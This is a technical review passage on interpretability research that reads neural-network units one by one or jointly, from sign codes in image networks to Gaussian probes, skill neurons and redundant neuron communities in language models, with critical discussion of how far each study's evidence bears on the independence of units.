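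Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, reports that classes become more distinct as a network gets wider. Gu multiplied each hidden unit's value by each output value, averaged the products for each class, and compared the classes. For MNIST networks with one hidden layer, the average similarity between classes fell from about 0.3 to almost 0 as width increased. The same measure, taken between the pixels and the hidden layer, stayed near 0.6. The drop from 0.3 is weaker evidence of selective hidden units than it seems, because Gu grouped the images by the network's prediction. The output values are part of every product behind that drop, and they differ between these groups by definition.

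*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) models each MNIST digit as a joint Gaussian distribution over the pixels and calculates which on/off patterns that distribution would most often produce in a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. It then checks how many test images have one of the predicted patterns. The Gaussian includes the covariances between pixels, so the predictions keep some of the dependence that a naive readout discards.

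Selective gates may be less common in networks that use batch normalization, such as ResNets. Davel and colleagues found that batch normalization, like other sources of noise in training, generally raised the perplexity of the patterns, so the near-perfect patterns of 2020 may depend partly on the plain training method. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues wanted the units in the last layer before the classifier to be consistently on or off for each class. They trained that layer with a steep activation function whose outputs are nearly always close to 0 or 1, then switched to exact on/off values. The resulting models were about as accurate as standard ones, or better, on several image datasets. A network can therefore classify well from on/off values in its last hidden layer if trained to do so.

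Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *The Sign Code*. They trained 540 models on MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The models included fully connected networks, ResNets and vision transformers, with four activation functions. They recorded only whether each value in the last hidden layer was above zero. They then labelled each test image by a vote among the training images whose patterns of above-zero values differed from its own in the fewest places. The vote's accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of the full model's in deep and wide networks, but the gap was much larger in shallow or narrow ones.

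The result doesn't depend on all images of a class having nearly the same last-layer values, because these networks had not reached that state. It also doesn't show that a naive gate readout would do as well, because the vote compares an image with whole patterns that occurred, so it can use relations between gates that a product of separate percentages ignores.

Göring and colleagues also changed the units' values to test how much the networks rely on the values' signs and sizes. Reversing the sign of a random 20% of values in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing. Replacing the size of every value with a random number, while keeping the signs, left ResNet-18 with 93% to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks by about 2 percentage points with tanh units, whose outputs are symmetric around zero, but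 by 32 to 36 points with the other three activation functions, including ReLU.

This is stronger evidence that the network uses the on/off states than any readout can give, but the two tests are not equally severe. Reversing the signs makes the outputs of active ReLU units negative, which never happens in normal operation, and leaves inactive units at zero. Part of the damage may come from these negative values. In the other test, Göring and colleagues recorded the correct signs from a run of the unmodified network and then imposed them at every layer. The accuracy of ResNet-18 shows that the network can classify images from the correct signs with random sizes, but not that it could have computed those signs without the original sizes.

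## Per-neuron readouts in language models

Most current language models are transformers. At each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers for every word, called the hidden state, and adds corrections to it. The layer's feedforward block produces some of these corrections, using thousands of units with an activation function, much like the hidden units of an image network. Researchers use "neuron" to mean either a feedforward unit or a single entry of the hidden state. They test whether these units distinguish classes such as past and present tense, or right and wrong answers, and must again choose whether to read them separately or jointly.

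### Votes by single units

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) used individual feedforward units as classifiers in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. A skill neuron is a unit whose value alone helps to solve a task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Each unit can only separate two groups of answers, so the method suits tasks with two possible answers better than tasks with many.

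Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, replaced the unit's value with an estimate of its influence. For a question and a candidate answer, the influence is how fast the answer's probability rises or falls as the unit's value increases. They built three classifiers from these estimates for 22 multiple-choice tasks, with 6,000 training and 1,000 test questions for nearly every task:

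- The sign vote records whether a unit usually raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer. For a new question, the unit votes for every candidate that fits this pattern.
- The size vote uses units whose influence is consistently highest, or consistently lowest, for the correct answer.
- The random forest trains many decision trees, which read the units jointly, and lets the trees vote.

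Both votes treat the units as independent and equally reliable. The table gives the test accuracy for Llama2-7B, a model with 352,256 feedforward units, when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Task | Guessing | The model's own answer | Sign vote | Size vote | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 25.0% | 49.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% | 83.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 33.3% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 67.4% |
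| Commonsense questions | 20.0% | 51.7% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| Most plausible continuation | 25.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 53.1% | 51.6% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% | 100.0% |

The forest scored exactly 100% on eight of the 22 tasks, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why. One of the eight was predicting an Amazon review's star rating from its text, where even a careful human reader would make mistakes. Overlap between training and test questions could produce such scores, so it is safer to ignore them.

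The forest's lead on news topics and implication is more believable, but it doesn't measure the effect of dependence. The size vote for news topics used two units, while the forest drew on 49,369. The forest can also give some units more weight than others, which would help even if the units were independent given the class. A naive readout would separate these effects, because it weights each unit by its evidence but ignores dependence. Joint reading isn't always better, since the size vote beat the forest by 5.5 points on plausible continuations when the prompt contained worked examples.

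Zhao and colleagues also varied how deep the trees could grow, using fewer trees as the depth limit rose. Results were best with 256 trees of at most 4 levels for commonsense questions, and with 4 trees of at most 256 levels for paraphrases. They conclude that different skills need different amounts of hierarchy. However, a tree trained on 6,000 questions will rarely need 256 levels, so the highest limits probably had no effect beyond cutting the number of trees.

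The results indirectly suggest that the units' errors are strongly dependent. Zhao and colleagues ranked all the units by usefulness, split the ranking into groups of 64, and found that even the least useful groups beat guessing. If 8,192 units each answered 55% of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. For paraphrases, they tried votes of up to 8,192 units, and the best one used 128 units and was right 79.2% of the time. The units must therefore tend to make mistakes on the same questions, unless a shared bias towards one answer made the larger votes less accurate.

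These votes are also less local than they look, because a unit's influence on the answer depends on every later layer, and therefore on many other units. Davel and colleagues wanted to measure what a researcher could learn from the unit's own value, which the votes don't show.

### A Gaussian probe that can score any group of units

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) modelled the units jointly. Their probe fits one multivariate Gaussian to the hidden states of each class, with a mean for every unit and a covariance for every pair. A hidden state in BERT, an early language model, has 768 units, so each class has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances.

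The Gaussian form makes it easy to drop units. If the hidden state h has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ within class y, then any subset C of its units has the distribution

p(h_C | y) = N(h_C; μ_C, Σ_CC)

where μ_C contains only the means of the chosen units, and Σ_CC only their rows and columns of Σ. This step is called marginalization. The researcher fits the full Gaussian once, deletes the unwanted rows and columns, and uses Bayes' rule to get a classifier for the remaining units.

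The method looks for the k units that give the correct labels the highest total log-probability. There are too many subsets to check them all, so it chooses units greedily. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the probe starts with the best single unit, tests every pair that includes it, keeps the best pair, and continues adding units one at a time in the same way. Choosing 50 of 768 units takes more than 37,000 tests. An ordinary classifier would have to be retrained for each test, as Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, but the Gaussian probe needs no retraining.

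A ranking that accounts for covariance can differ from one that scores units separately. For example, the earlier pair of units had mean differences of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. If a third, independent unit has a mean difference of 0.5, it ranks second when units are scored separately. But adding it to the first unit raises the squared discriminability from 1.00 to only 1.25, while adding the correlated unit raises it to 1.69, so the greedy method selects the correlated unit second.

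Greedy selection can still miss information that only a pair of units carries. Suppose two units rise and fall together in one class and move in opposite directions in the other, while each unit alone has the same distribution in both classes. The fitted Gaussian would separate the classes well using both units, but neither unit helps as a first choice or when added without the other to a group of unrelated units.

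### Overconfidence without the independence assumption

Stańczak and colleagues tested the Gaussian probe on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute, such as gender in Portuguese. They compared it with a linear probe and with two new probes trained to work on any subset of units. The Gaussian probe was often the most accurate. To judge its probabilities, they subtracted the held-out log-loss from the attribute's entropy and divided the result by that entropy. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the class frequencies.

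| Number of units | Gaussian probe | Linear probe | Best of the two new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 768 | −1,067.08 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

For an attribute with an entropy of 1 bit, the Gaussian probe's last score corresponds to an average log-loss of 1,068 bits. The scores vary widely between attributes, so a few very bad cases probably dominate this average. Even so, the probe chooses well but with far too much confidence. This looks just like the failure of a naive readout, but the probe models every pairwise covariance, so extreme probabilities alone do not prove that a readout has ignored dependence.

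Stańczak and colleagues attribute the problem to units that don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Scarce data may also contribute, because the researchers kept attribute values with as few as 20 examples, far too few to estimate 295,296 quantities without relying heavily on the prior. The fitted Gaussian can then be much too narrow in some directions, and a new word that falls outside it produces a very large log-likelihood ratio.

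As with LDA, setting the off-diagonal covariances to zero would give a naive version of this probe, and comparing it with the full version would be a fairly clean test. Stańczak and colleagues instead compared probes that differ in several ways at once.

### A good ranking or a good classifier

Researchers often judge a ranking of units by training a classifier on the top units and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. They used three rankings:

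- The linear ranking orders units by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking is the greedy one described above.
- The "probeless" ranking orders units by the difference between their class averages, so it needs no classifier and ignores dependence completely.

They then gave each ranking to the linear and Gaussian classifiers, and also tried random and reversed rankings. All the proper rankings beat the random one in only about half of the combinations. In some of the others, the Gaussian classifier scored higher with a random or reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best units. In the rest, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear classifier beat it even when the linear classifier used reversed rankings. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more units, occasionally below what always guessing the most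 common label would achieve.

The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking of units than with its own when it used only a few units, but worse when it used many. This is consistent with the greedy method being good at finding a few complementary units but missing useful ones later.

Some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy came from memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and measured how well each classifier learned these labels. With enough units, the Gaussian classifier learned them better than the linear one did, relative to each classifier's accuracy on the real task. A high score can therefore mean that the classifier identifies the word from the units and recalls its label, rather than that the units represent grammar in general.

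Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods without using classifiers, by measuring how much their top units overlapped. For parts of speech in BERT, the overlap with a consensus ranking was 0.53 for the probeless method, 0.17 for the Gaussian method and 0.02 for a random ranking. They suggest that the low score casts doubt on the Gaussian method, but a method that accounts for dependence between units should also score low. If ten units carry the same evidence, the probeless method ranks all ten near the top, while the Gaussian method, which selects units greedily, picks one and then favors units that add new evidence.

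Their classifier tests suggest that such repetition is common. A linear classifier for parts of speech was 92% accurate with 100 randomly chosen units, compared with 98% for the best ranking they tested, so most of the information was available without selecting particular units.

### Encoded and used information

A layer can encode an attribute that the rest of the model does not use. To find out which units the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of the top-ranked units and looked at the words the model then predicted. Ideally, the change would alter only the attribute, for example by turning "makes" into "made".

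Setting units to zero had little effect. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 did not increase the model's errors. Shifting units towards the average of the other class had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units from the probeless ranking changed only the gender in 37% of predictions, while 49% of predictions were wrong in some way. Zeroing the same 50 units never changed only the gender and made 1% of predictions wrong.

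The best ranking for a small classifier differed from the best ranking for changing the output. For Spanish number in layer 12, the probeless ranking changed the number and nothing else in 40% of predictions, using 80 units. The linear ranking reached 23% with 150 units, and the Gaussian ranking 16% with 140. The order was different for English tense in layer 12, where the linear ranking reached 51% and the probeless ranking 46%, though the linear ranking used twice as many units.

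The test probably favours the probeless ranking. It shifts each unit by a multiple of the difference between the unit's class averages, and the ranking uses the same difference, so the units with large differences receive the largest shifts. The multiple was as high as 8 for the top unit, which may push it far outside its normal range. The results show that the model responds to these units, but they are weaker evidence about which ranking best describes the model's normal operation.

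A more recent method, *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks for the units a model uses and needs no trained classifier. It scores each unit by how strongly it pushes the hidden state in the direction of its block's total correction. It then fits a Gaussian to each unit's scores across many texts and ranks the units by a cautious estimate of their average score. Suppressing the top units for a subject such as mathematics damaged that ability more than other abilities.

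RACE doesn't need units to be independent, because it never multiplies evidence across them, but dependence still affects its scores. Suppose a unit contributes a correction of length 1, and the rest of the block contributes one of length 2 at a right angle to it. The unit scores 0.45. If the block also contains an exact copy of the unit, the total correction points closer to the direction the two share, and each scores 0.71. A repeated unit thus ranks higher in RACE, while adding the copy would bring no benefit in the greedy Gaussian method.

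### Likelihood ratios with learned weights

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used the readout most similar to that of Davel and colleagues. They wanted to predict whether a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, so their two classes were correct and incorrect answers. They defined a unit's value as the change in one entry of the hidden state from one layer to the next.

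In one version of their method, Dakhmouche and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each unit for each class and calculated the log-likelihood ratio. They kept the 100 units that individually best separated the classes and used logistic regression to learn their weights together, whereas a naive readout would add up the ratios from all the units. This is the repair described earlier, which preserves each unit's curve but not its full weight. They fitted the densities on 99,842 questions and the weights on a separate set of about 14,000, then tested on questions they had not used to fit the regression.

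The table compares this method with a regression on the units' raw values and with the model's own confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, raw values | AUROC, likelihood ratios | Calibration error, own confidence | Calibration error, likelihood ratios |
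|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8045 | 0.8074 | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8269 | 0.8274 | 25.8% | 2.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7888 | 0.7915 | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7648 | 0.7687 | 19.6% | 3.0% |

The likelihood ratios add almost nothing to the raw values. This would be expected if most units have similar variances in both classes, because the ratios are then nearly linear functions of the raw values. The low calibration error isn't evidence that the units are independent, because the regression weights were fitted to produce good probabilities.

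The AUROC scores are some evidence that the units are strongly dependent. If 100 units were independent and each had class means only 0.3 standard deviations apart, their combined AUROC would be 0.98. The regression used the 100 most useful units and reached about 0.8. Either these units separate the classes more weakly than that, or they carry largely the same information. Dakhmouche and colleagues don't report the mean differences needed to tell which.

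The main method predicts each unit from the previous layer, separately for correct and incorrect answers, and compares how well the two predictions fit. This should remove some of the dependence that comes from shared inputs. The method did about as well as the simple Gaussians, but shared inputs could still be a problem, because the prediction used only 16 summary numbers from the previous layer and the regression could already correct for repeated evidence.

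### Why a unit with one job can still depend on others

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the units in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. This challenges the view, which most researchers held for years, that a typical unit in a language model mixes unrelated concepts, which would make reading units one by one of little use. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

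If a unit's positive and negative activations represent different things, a readout that fits a flexible curve to each unit has an advantage over a linear probe, which must use the same slope for both. But units that each detect only one thing may still not be independent, because independence depends on how units vary together within a class. For example, ten units could each be easy to interpret but redundant because they all detect the same thing.

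Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of units that repeatedly influence the same predictions. For each of ten million texts, they estimated every feedforward unit's influence on the predicted next word and kept the top five units in each layer. They linked pairs of units that appeared together far more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked units into communities.

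They then tested each community on new texts. A community passed if removing its units substantially changed the prediction and if keeping them while removing nearly all other feedforward units in the same layers preserved it. Communities of at most 128 units passed in at least one layer for 10.3% of texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The small groups this method can find therefore leave most predictions unexplained.

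One community has six units in six different layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six on 100 texts, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction:

| Units kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest unit | 0.68 |
| The strongest unit and its best partner | 0.07 |
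| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Not every community works this way. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A naive readout multiplies the evidence from each unit, so it would count repeated signals as new evidence. Suppose the two classes are next words that start with a vowel and next words that don't, and the two are equally common. Six units are all on after "an" and off otherwise, and "an" comes before 20% of the first class and 1% of the second. When the units are on, the correct odds of a vowel are 20 to 1, but the product gives 64 million to 1. When they are off, the correct probability of a vowel is 45%, but the product gives 22%. Each unit clearly detects one thing, the word "an", but the class also includes words that follow other text,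 so the units switch on and off together within the class.

In the real community, each of the six units is in a different layer, so a readout of one layer would include only one of them. The problem would arise in a readout that pools units from many layers, like those used by Zhao and colleagues and by Dakhmouche and colleagues. Other communities are more concentrated. One that performs addition has eight units in two layers, so at least four share a layer.

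Units in the same layer can behave almost identically. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) assigned roles to 27 of the 3,072 feedforward units in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Five of them push the prediction towards common function words such as "the" and "in". For each pair of the five, Balogh divided the number of words on which both units were on by the number on which at least one was. The result was at least 0.91 for every pair and 0.998 for the closest.

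The lower figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two independent units that are each on 95% of the time would score about 0.90. The closest pair scores far above that. But Balogh didn't measure the dependence that remains within a fixed class, so even that pair's score doesn't show how much a naive readout of a particular class would lose.

### The missing test on a large model

None of these probing studies multiplies fitted densities across the units of a large language model and then tests the independence assumption. Zhao and colleagues compare reading units separately with reading them jointly, but the votes and forests they compare use different units and weights. The Gaussian probe models dependence between units from the start. Dakhmouche and colleagues fit the densities that a naive readout needs, but then learn the weights.

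Their setup would need only small changes. A researcher could give all 100 likelihood ratios a weight of 1, add the prior log-odds, and compare the log-loss with that of the learned weights. A shuffle test would then show whether dependence or poorly fitted Gaussians caused the difference. The same test would be more demanding on all the units, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 127,000 of these ratios per answer, and even weak correlations among them could make the combined prediction far too confident.
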